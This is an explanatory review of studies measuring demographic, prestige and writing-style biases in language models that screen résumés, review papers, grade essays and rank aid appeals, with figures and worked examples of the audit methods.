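Dividing data into 98 occupations will produce some gaps by chance, so it matters whether the researchers planned the comparison in advance. Elass registered the experiment for *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024) two years before publication. The public entry lists gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates across various occupations as the main outcomes. It includes no prediction of gaps in opposite directions, and the detailed analysis plan is not public.

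Two other studies make chance an unlikely explanation. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave several mid-sized downloadable models 332,044 real job advertisements and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Women had lower callback rates in male-dominated occupations and higher rates in female-associated ones. These effects did not cancel out because most models favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created more than 14,000 CVs to represent the Mexican labour market and changed only the name and stated gender. CVs for truck driving jobs scored higher when the applicant was presented as a man, while those for nursing and primary school teaching scored higher when the applicant was presented as a woman.

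The Bocconi results also varied with the model and with how the researchers signalled gender. Stating a gender did not always have the same effect as using a name. Telling the models to be neutral changed little, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. The experiments were in English, used the US labour market as their reference, and did not follow real applicants.

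### Decisions that change with the name in no consistent direction

In the Bocconi study, the direction of the gap depends on the occupation, so an auditor can find it by checking one job at a time. Another problem would survive even that check. In this invented example, a model scores four applicants for one job, first under name A and then under name B:

| Applicant | Score with name A | Score with name B |
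|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 8 |
| Third | 7 | 7 |
| Fourth | 5 | 5 |
| **Average** | **6.5** | **6.5** |

With a cut-off of 7, two of the four applicants advance under each name, so the callback gap is zero and the impact ratio is 1. Yet the first applicant advances only with name A and the second only with name B. The score differences are +2, −2, 0 and 0, which average to zero, but the average is one point if the signs are ignored. This is instability, meaning that the model treats identical content differently depending on the name, but no group consistently benefits.

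In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for instability in summaries of applicants, which a recruiter or another model might read in place of the résumé. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from a US government database of occupational tasks and matched them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Qwen 2.5) produced 982,656 summaries.

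Every summary had four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the job. The models had to refer to every applicant as "they". A model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also ran each prompt twice with the same name to measure how much variation to expect from repetition alone.

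The facts barely changed. Average length differed between groups by less than one word, and the positive or negative tone was practically identical. The first three sentences stayed close to the résumé, although the third varied more than the first. The name influenced the fourth sentence more, mostly in extreme cases. The researchers measured how subjective each fourth sentence was and how much initiative it attributed to the applicant. They counted a difference as large if only 5% of repeats with the same name exceeded it. In the three downloadable models, changing the name produced large differences more often than repeating the same name did. In GPT-4o-mini, it produced them about as often.

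In one extreme case, Llama credited an applicant for chief executive with "the ability to direct staff" when the application had an Asian woman's name, and with "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when it had a Black man's name. An automatic measure of initiative, scored from 0 to 1, gave the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90. A human reader might see much less difference, and the study included no recruiters.

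It did test whether the wording affected another model's decision. Gemma and GPT-4o-mini scored applicants from 1 to 10 for overall fit, using the résumé, the full summary or only its fourth sentence. The researchers then counted how often two names on the same résumé led to different decisions. Eight names make 28 pairs, so if *k* of the eight versions reach the cut-off:

share of pairs with different decisions = k(8 − k) ÷ 28

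If all eight pass or all eight fail, the share is zero. If six pass, it is 12 ÷ 28, or 43%. The table shows the average over 5,000 sets of eight summaries written by Gemma, with a cut-off of 6. It also shows how often an applicant's best and worst scores were at least two points apart.

| Judge | What it read | Pairs with different decisions | Scores at least two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.6% | 5.4% |
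| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 4.4% | 8.3% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, that pattern disappeared or became negligible. An audit of group averages would have shown an improvement, even though individual decisions became less stable.

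The full summaries were much less of a problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they led to slightly fewer conflicting decisions than the résumés did. Results remained highly unstable mainly where the fourth sentences had differed most in how much initiative they attributed to the applicant. In the most variable tenth of cases, scores based on the full summary differed by two points or more 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the résumés.

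How much of this instability is due to names is also debatable. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused an extreme change, the judgement also changed sharply when the researchers repeated the prompt with the same name. New names therefore mostly changed judgements that were already unstable. The identity a name suggests still seems to matter, because two names from different racial groups were more likely to produce an extreme change than two from the same group, while a difference in the names' length had no effect.

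A decision that depends on chance is hardly better for the applicant than one that depends on a name. But Nghiem and colleagues point out that, because of the overlap, running each application twice would flag roughly three quarters of the high-risk cases for human review, without employers needing to know the applicant's race or gender.

### The wording of the advertisement

Most name audits keep the wording of the job advertisement fixed, but *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* varied it. Some advertisements used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", while others stressed cooperation. In a separate experiment on race, some promised equal opportunity, and others used phrases that can favour people from the same background as the existing staff, such as "seamless cultural fit" or "polished professional style".

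Six small models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate, as a job board might, rather than screening applicants in the ordinary way. The prompt stated the candidate's gender or race and added only that the person was exploring new opportunities. It listed no qualifications, so gender or race had unusual weight.

| Candidate | Assertive or exclusionary advertisement | Cooperative or inclusive advertisement | Difference |
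|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |
| White | 6.16 | 7.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 6.25 | 8.45 | 2.20 |
| Asian | 6.69 | 8.26 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic | 6.41 | 8.38 | 1.97 |

Averaged over both kinds of advertisement, women scored about 7.1 and men about 7.0, but women had a clear advantage in cooperative jobs and a very small disadvantage in assertive ones. The drop in scores from cooperative to assertive jobs was significant for women but not for men, though the study does not report a direct test of whether the two drops differ. The wording made no detectable difference when the models were given only the job title, but the drop for women was nearly as large as before when they were given only the description.

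The exclusionary wording in the advertisements mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive wording had given non-white candidates. The study describes the race results as a penalty for these candidates. Their scores did fall furthest, but from a much higher starting level, and even with the exclusionary advertisements, no non-white group scored below white candidates on average. Mistral was the exception, scoring non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the wording was exclusionary.

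The researchers also had the models play job seekers and rate their own interest in each job. Exclusionary wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when no race was stated, 0.68 when the job seeker was labeled white, and 1.60 when the job seeker was labeled Black. These ratings show what the models associate with the labels, but not whether real people would be put off applying.

### Dialect and implicit associations

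An applicant's way of writing or speaking can also be a demographic cue. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, gave models text in African American English and in standard American English without mentioning the writer's race. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for writers of African American English, as Keita and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Training on human preferences taught the models to avoid openly negative statements about Black people, but they still judged speakers of the dialect more negatively.

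The newest model that study tested was GPT-4, so its measurements are now mainly of historical interest. But the small score gaps between names in newer models do not show that the problem has gone, because a name audit uses the same prose in every version of an application. In the Texas teaching audit, for example, all eight versions of each application kept the applicant's own way of speaking in the interview transcript. If a model had marked down a dialect, it would have done so equally in every version, and the comparison would have shown no gap.

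A model can reject a stereotype when a question states it directly and still rely on it in another task. *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by adapting the implicit association test, which uses response times to measure how readily people link groups with ideas. The researchers instead had models pair words with groups, such as science or the arts with men's or women's names. They also had the models make decisions about two people, such as which candidate should get which role. Eight models that generally did well on direct questions about bias showed stereotypes in these tasks.

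Later hiring audits support part of this result. When the models that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested had to choose between a man and a woman, they sorted them into stereotypical occupations. But such comparisons do not always favour the traditionally advantaged group. All 22 models in Rozado's audit chose women more often than men when comparing two CVs. A word association is therefore a reason to test a particular decision, but it does not reliably predict the outcome.

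### New stereotypes from feedback

The biases described so far come from associations a model already has when it receives an application. A model that learns how its earlier choices turned out could also form new associations, even about equally capable groups.

Suppose workers from two groups each succeed 80% of the time. An employer hires one person from each group, then always hires from the group with the better record. The chance that the first worker from group A succeeds and the first from group B fails is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, and the reverse is equally likely. So in 32% of cases, a single round makes one group look better. The employer never hires from the other group again, so that group's record stays at zero successes out of one, while the favoured group's record settles near 80%. Each later success seems to confirm the choice, and the employer gets no new evidence about the other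 group that could correct the mistake.

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and the University of Chicago, had language models play a hiring game of this kind. The models assigned members of invented groups to jobs and received feedback on whether each hire succeeded. The groups were equal in ability, and their names carried no existing stereotypes. The models still came to reserve certain jobs for certain groups. This tendency was stronger in the models than in human players, and stronger in newer and larger models. Rewarding the models for trying out different groups reduced it most reliably.

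A hiring agent that keeps notes on which recruits did well could develop a bias from chance differences in those results. This can't happen to a model that judges each résumé separately and never receives the results. A name audit before the agent starts work would miss this bias because it would not exist yet. An average over many employers might not reveal it later either, since chance would bias some agents against one group and some against another.

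## Do models that review papers and grade essays respond to who wrote them and how?

A model that reviews a research paper or grades an essay judges a piece of work, so facts about the author should matter even less than they do in hiring. Audits have found that an author's affiliation with a prestigious university usually raises a model's scores slightly. Confident wording has a larger effect on several recent models, and hiding the author's name does not reduce that effect.

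### Models in real peer review

In peer review, researchers score each other's papers and recommend which ones a journal or conference should accept. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied reviewers at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference that received 24,661 papers. The organisers banned some reviewers of ordinary research papers from using language models at all, and let the rest use them to understand a paper or polish their own text, but not to judge the paper.

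In an anonymous survey after the conference, 50.5% of the 1,311 reviewers who responded said they had used a language model, including 22.5% of those under the ban. Among those under the looser rule, 16.2% said they had a model draft an outline or part of a review, and 14.8% said they had one identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, although the rule forbade both.

These figures depend on what people were willing to admit, and the survey left out reviewers whom the organisers had already caught. A program that detects AI-written text classed only 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the looser rule, which suggests that AI use was more common than the survey found. Kim and colleagues caution that such classifications are imperfect.

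The rule made almost no difference to average scores or acceptance rates. Among papers whose authors would accept either rule, the organisers randomly moved a tenth to the ban. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser rule, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. The similar averages are reassuring, but the comparison is not a test of bias, because opposite effects could cancel out and many reviewers in both groups used a model anyway.

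Some conferences give models a more direct role. AAAI-26, another large conference, attached an AI-generated review to each of 22,977 papers, which the committee members deciding on those papers could read (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*).

### Changing only the author's details

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, which had accepted half and rejected half. The models received each paper's full text with an invented author and an institution below the title, wrote a short, critical review and gave a rating from 1 to 10. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT and Cambridge, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State University and the University of Lagos. The researchers compared every higher-ranked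 version of a paper with every lower-ranked version and counted how often each was rated higher.

They did this count with two kinds of rating. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. The hard rating is the single most likely one. The soft rating is the average of all ten, weighted by their probabilities:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

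Suppose a model reviews the same paper under two universities and assigns these probabilities, with zero for every other rating:

| Rating | University A | University B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 7 | 30% | 20% |

The hard rating is 6 for both universities, so they tie. The soft rating is 5 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.3 = 6.2 for University A and 5 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.2 = 6.0 for University B, so University A wins.

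The table covers papers that ICLR accepted. Each cell shows the percentage of comparisons won by the stronger-ranked institution, then the percentage won by the weaker-ranked one. The rest were ties. The study reports only hard ratings for the last two models.

| Model | Hard ratings | Soft ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 68.6 / 26.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 | 52.8 / 44.5 |
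| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 52.1 / 35.4 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 | 53.0 / 44.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 49.8 / 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 56.8 / 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | – |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | – |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked institutions, and in a separate test this preference was statistically significant for each. The pattern was the same for papers that ICLR had rejected, and usually a little stronger.

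Macharla Vasu and colleagues see the jump from 4.3% to 68.6% in Ministral as hidden favouritism that later training has masked. A simpler explanation is that rounding to whole numbers could hide the preference by producing ties, without any training to conceal it. Among comparisons that had a winner, the stronger-ranked institution won 4.3 ÷ (4.3 + 1.5) = 74% with hard ratings and 68.6 ÷ (68.6 + 26.6) = 72% with soft ratings. The soft ratings broke nearly all the ties, but the stronger-ranked institution's share of wins stayed about the same. In the other six models with both kinds of rating, this share differs by less than eight percentage points between hard and soft.

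As in the résumé tests of embedding models, a win rate doesn't show how large a difference is. The researchers rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so 6.01 against 6.00 counts as a win, just as 8 against 6 would.

The researchers therefore simulated decisions for four of the models, based on ICLR's real acceptance rate, and counted how many papers moved from rejection to acceptance when author details were shown. With QwQ 32B, 21.4% of rejected papers moved to acceptance when the author was at a stronger-ranked institution and 17.5% when the author was at a weaker-ranked one, so most of the change came from showing any author at all. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the figures were 16.7% and 10.3%. Across the four models, the advantage of the stronger-ranked institution was between 2 and 6 percentage points.

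An author's career details often influenced ratings more than their institution did. Every model tended to rate a paper higher when its author had 100 publications at top venues than when the author had none, and three models did so in more than 40% of comparisons for accepted papers. Nearly all the models also rated a senior researcher's paper above an undergraduate's more often than the reverse. Gender had no consistent effect. Mistral Small and GPT-4o Mini tended to rate women higher, while other models tended to rate men higher or favored different genders depending on the institution.

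Some of the written reviews cited the institution as a reason. A Gemini review said that a Nigerian affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and another model's review called Carnegie Mellon "a good sign".

However, four of the eight weaker-ranked universities were in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Vietnam, and none of the stronger-ranked ones were. The authors' names also matched their university's country. A preference for MIT over the University of Gondar could therefore reflect the country or the author's name as well as the ranking.

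### Does the prestige effect hold up?

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by pairing American universities in the same state, Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini acted as both journal editor and specialist reviewer for ten papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. They ran each of five prompts 50 times for every combination of 40 author names, four universities and ten papers, which gave 80,000 responses per prompt. Another 500 responses per prompt had no author details, for a total of 402,500.

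The model scored papers from the less prestigious universities about 1.0% lower on quality when acting as editor and 0.6% lower when acting as reviewer, a difference of a point or less on the 1-to-100 scale. The editor's penalty appeared in the physical, biological and social sciences, and it remained statistically significant in each field after correction for multiple tests.

The effect on rejections was less certain. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of papers from the less prestigious universities, against a baseline of 6.7%. That difference barely reached significance (p = 0.045), and no result for prestige and rejection within a single field survived the correction. One result for women did survive it. They fared worse relative to men at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, by 0.6% in reviewer scores and 1.6 percentage points in rejections.

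The study's 402,500 responses come from repeated tests of only ten papers and four universities. They measure very precisely how GPT-4o-mini responds to these, but provide little evidence about other papers. All ten papers had already passed peer review at a selective journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers, but they did not test any.

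Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no prestige effect. Two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, first with no author details and then with high- or low-prestige affiliations. The audit produced 9,900 reviews, including some of papers into which Alharbi had inserted errors. These are the average scores out of 10 for the papers without inserted errors:

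| Model | No author details | High prestige | Low prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 7.43 | 7.44 | 7.38 |
| Pixtral-Large | 7.11 | 7.13 | 7.08 |

The two audits' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Alharbi's results, the high-prestige versions score 0.06 and 0.05 points higher, which is about 0.8% and 0.7% of the score. Howell and colleagues measured a penalty of the same size but, unlike Alharbi, had enough repetitions to distinguish it from chance.

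Alharbi's audit also had features that could hide an effect. The low-prestige institutions were fictitious, so the models could not have learned a poor reputation for them. The models also gave almost every paper a similar score, which left little room for them to favour prestigious institutions. Human reviewers averaged 3.4 for papers that were clear rejections and 6.8 for clear acceptances, while both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group when they read only the text. The models detected just 12.1% of the inserted errors, and that rate did not depend on the author's affiliation.

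The prestige effect runs in the same direction in all nine models in the affiliation study, in GPT-4o-mini's scores for three scientific fields, and, as Howell and colleagues note, in an earlier experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers. The effect is modest, about 1% of a score, and its influence on decisions is uncertain. No human reviewers judged the same papers in these audits, so they can't show whether prestige affects models more than it affects people. None of the three tested a model released in 2026.

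### Confident wording and fluent English

Anonymised papers still show how their authors write. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects models' reviews, using 504 anonymised papers from ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. One version imitated the vocabulary and sentence patterns typical of native English writers and another those typical of non-native writers, both without grammatical mistakes. A third sounded more confident and a fourth more cautious. Six models then reviewed one version at a time.

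Native-sounding English made little difference. The models preferred it 0.9 to 1.3 times as often as the non-native version, and none of these preferences was statistically significant. To check that the two versions differed enough for a bias to show, the researchers told three of the models to give weight to linguistic style. Those models then preferred the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

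Confidence mattered much more. All six models significantly preferred the confident version. In each cell of the table, the number for the confident version comes first.

| Model | Higher rating (% of papers) | Average rating out of 10 | Accepted in this version only (% of papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 / 8 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6 / 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 / 6 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0 / 2.8 |
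| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 / 27 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1 / 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 / 9 | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 / 10 | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55 / 19 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6 / 7.9 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 106 of the 504 papers would pass only in the confident version and about 14 only in the cautious one. Gemma's and Qwen's scores also differed clearly between the two versions, but nearly all of them were well above the acceptance threshold of 4.5, so hardly any decisions changed.

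Some of these changed decisions are random. When the researchers had each model review the same paper ten times, Gemini's ratings typically varied by about 1.2 points and Claude Sonnet's by about 0.5. Gemini also made different decisions on the native and non-native versions of 22% of papers, but favored each version about equally often. The effect of confidence is therefore the difference between the two numbers in the last column, which is 18 percentage points for Claude Sonnet and 5 for Gemini.

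The difference in scores seems to come mainly from a penalty for caution. The original papers contained about 1.5 hedges (expressions such as "may" or "appears to") per thousand words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious rewriting was a much bigger change. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered their scores in all three models tested this way.

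Whether this is a bias depends on whether a hedge changes the claim. In one example, the confident version describes a method that changes a paper's style while "preserving" its content, and the cautious version has the method "seeking to preserve" it. The cautious version is a weaker claim, and a careful human reviewer might also be less impressed by it. An automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1, the lowest score of the four. The score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedges and similar expressions, which suggests that the rest of the content was mostly intact. Still, a reviewer that rewards confidence gives authors a reason to stop hedging even when their evidence calls for it.

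### Papers written with AI

Language models now help to write papers as well as review them. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined whether models favour model-written prose, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%.

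At first, AI-assisted reviews seemed to favour AI-assisted papers. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025:

| Paper | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Ratings were higher in AI-assisted reviews, by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 points for other papers. Most of this 0.38-point difference comes from differences in paper quality, because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers and AI-assisted papers were more often weak. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower and 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher.

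Most of the large apparent preference in the raw averages disappeared when the researchers compared human and AI-assisted reviews of the same paper. The extra leniency fell from 0.38 to about 0.10 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. They also found no significant difference when they used this method within groups of papers of similar quality. Some of those groups contained few AI-assisted papers, one of them only 29, so a small preference could still exist.

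Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o gave nearly all papers a rating between 6 and 7, whatever their quality, a narrow range similar to the one in Alharbi's audit. Human reviewers who used a model still distinguished strong papers from weak ones, though less sharply than those who worked without one.

A paper can also state how its authors used AI, as ICLR requires from 2027. Leysen and colleagues tested whether this statement affects a model's rating. They replaced only the text of the statement in 150 real submissions. The versions described no AI use, AI help with writing, code or research, an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, or an AI that did all the work. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, produced 23,652 reviews.

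Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not detectably lower ratings. The average rating differed from that of the no-AI version by −0.07 to +0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings of three reviewers. Argon's fell by 0.48 points when it gave only a rating and by 0.32 when it wrote a review first. All six reviewers gave lower ratings to a paper said to be written entirely by AI, with drops of 0.22 to 4.12 points.

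Leysen and colleagues point out that the models lowered the rating of an otherwise identical paper without checking its code or data, though a reader might reasonably doubt experiments that an AI agent ran. This penalty also gives authors a reason to understate what the AI did. However, the study used one wording for each level of AI use, and its agent statement was blunter than most real ones.

The difference between hard and soft ratings matters for Jev, one of the six reviewers, when a conference ranks papers to decide which to accept. Jev returns a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. A statement disclosing the use of an agent lowered its most likely (hard) rating by 0.11 points on average and its probability-weighted (soft) rating by 0.44. The researchers then simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers and added the statement to one accepted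 paper at a time. Excluding rejections that a second review would have caused anyway, the statement caused 13% of the accepted papers to be rejected when the conference ranked papers by the hard rating and 77% when it ranked them by the soft rating.

The weighted rating took 111 different values, with many accepted papers just above the cut-off, while the most likely rating took at most six. The weighted rating therefore revealed preferences that whole-number ratings conceal. No real review form accepts such fractional ratings, but an organisation that ranked people or papers by a model's probabilities would let these preferences affect real decisions.

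### What double-blind review removes

In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. A model reviewing a paper this way receives no name, university, career stage or publication record, which removes the direct cause of the effects in the affiliation study and in the audit by Howell and colleagues. Many journals still use single-blind review, in which reviewers can see who wrote the paper. The large machine learning conferences already hide authors' identities from reviewers, so a prestige effect measured with visible names does not apply directly to them.

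Removing the names may not hide who wrote a paper if the model recognises it. GPT-4o-mini identified who really wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers even though it had no internet access, probably because earlier versions or news coverage were in its training data. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers. Human reviewers also often guess who wrote an anonymous paper, but an editor can at least test in advance whether a model recognises it.

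Double-blind review does not remove the advantage of confident wording, since all the papers in the style study were anonymous and the confident versions still did better. Reviewers also still see the AI-use statement, although a conference could collect it without showing it to them, as Leysen and colleagues suggest. Hiding the author's identity does not prevent lenient scores for weak papers either, because models give those scores whoever the author is.

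### Writing style in graded work

Schools and universities can hide a student's name from a model too, but not how the student writes. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how much writing style affects grades, using 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They wrote a good answer to each question, then made three altered versions, one with grammatical errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The 180 altered answers were meant to have the same content as the originals.

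Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded all the answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only the content and explicitly said not to deduct points for grammar, style or informal language. They deducted points from the essays anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama: points lost | Llama: effect size | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
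| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The effect size is Cohen's *d*, which here measures how consistent a penalty is from one essay to the next:

*d* = average penalty ÷ standard deviation of the penalties

Llama's penalty for informal language had a standard deviation of about 0.45 points (1.90 ÷ 4.25), so most essays lost close to two points. Qwen's penalty for non-native phrasing was smaller than its penalty for informal language, but it varied less, so its effect size was larger.

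In mathematics and programming, the only significant penalty among the twelve combinations of model, subject and style was the 0.40 points Qwen took off for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A correct equation is easy to recognise however the student explains it. The models also gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, which left little room for differences. An essay has no single correct answer, and its content is harder to separate from its wording. An informal version of an argument may also be less precise, so part of the penalty on essays could reflect a real loss of quality.

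The penalty for non-native phrasing seems to conflict with the style study, where native-sounding English made almost no difference. However, the research papers in the style study stayed grammatical and publishable in every version, whereas the student answers contained misplaced articles and phrases such as "2x is becoming 8". The models in the style study were also mostly newer. Together, the results suggest that models react more to visible errors than to the subtler habits of a non-native writer. Many students learning English make such errors in their essays, so removing their names would not protect them, just as it would not protect the dialect speakers in the earlier study of job suggestions.

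### Does recognising a student's first language affect the score?

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested GPT-4o on 5,592 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The essays covered six topics and came from a public collection of more than 25,000. In separate sessions, the model guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker and scored the essay from 1 to 6. The researchers then compared the model's scores with those of trained human raters.

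Averaged over the topics, GPT-4o correctly guessed whether the writer was a native speaker about 82% of the time. About 90% of the essays were by native speakers, so always answering "native" would have been right more often. The best evidence that the model could tell native from non-native writers comes from the topic with the most non-native writers, where it was right 86% of the time and always answering "native" would have been right 75% of the time.

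When the model guessed correctly, its scores agreed better with the human scores overall. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.633 for essays with a correct guess and 0.485 for the rest. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

Non-native writers did not get this improvement. Among the essays with a correct guess, the average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, while among the other essays it was 0.04 points smaller. A statistical model that included both factors also linked correct recognition of non-native writers to larger errors, although one of the six topics showed the opposite pattern. Gender made little difference to the scoring errors.

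This does not show that recognising a student's first language caused the errors. The guess and the score came from separate sessions, so the model could not use its guess when it graded. More likely, the essays with the most obvious non-native features were both the easiest to identify and the hardest to score. The sample was also uneven, with only 561 essays by non-native writers, two thirds of them on a single topic.

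A larger error also does not necessarily mean a lower grade, since an average of absolute errors treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low. Other studies of English learners have found errors in their favour, or no difference between groups. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites an experiment in which a GPT model trained to score essays was more lenient than human raters, most of all towards German speakers. Yang and colleagues cite another in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not differ significantly by first language.

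## How much of a measured bias comes from the design of the audit?

The audits described so far differ in their models, documents, cues and response formats, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. A better test keeps the models and documents fixed and changes only the question. Lukk (2026) ran such a test in *FairFund-Bench*, using appeals for charitable aid. The models rated minority claimants slightly higher when judging appeals one at a time, but ranked some of them slightly lower when comparing appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran then looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it, although their lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule it out.

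### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, and varied the reason for the need. For example, one person lost a job when sales were weak, while another lost a job after missing shifts because of drinking. The claimants' names came from 40 pairs of first and last names associated with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. People in an earlier survey had rated the names about equally for competence and hard work.

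Fourteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked bundles of two to five appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each bundle.

The bundles came in two forms. In a transparent bundle, which might compare four races, the appeals are identical except for the names, so the purpose of the comparison is easy to guess. In a disguised bundle, each claimant also has a different story. A model might then prefer one claimant because of the story, so Lukk rotated names and stories across sets of four bundles:

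| Bundle | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

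Each group appears once in each position and once with each story, so an advantage for the first position or for a sad story helps every group equally. Any difference left in the averages must come from something else, such as the names.

In the single ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed an average of 0.067 positions below white claimants, or about one place in every 15 lists. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions below white claimants, which chance could explain, and Black claimants showed no detectable difference from white claimants.

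Asian claimants were therefore the only group for whom the direction of the bias clearly changed. The cause of that change is also uncertain, because the models rated appeals only one at a time and ranked them only in groups. The difference could come from the ranking task or from being given several claimants at once.

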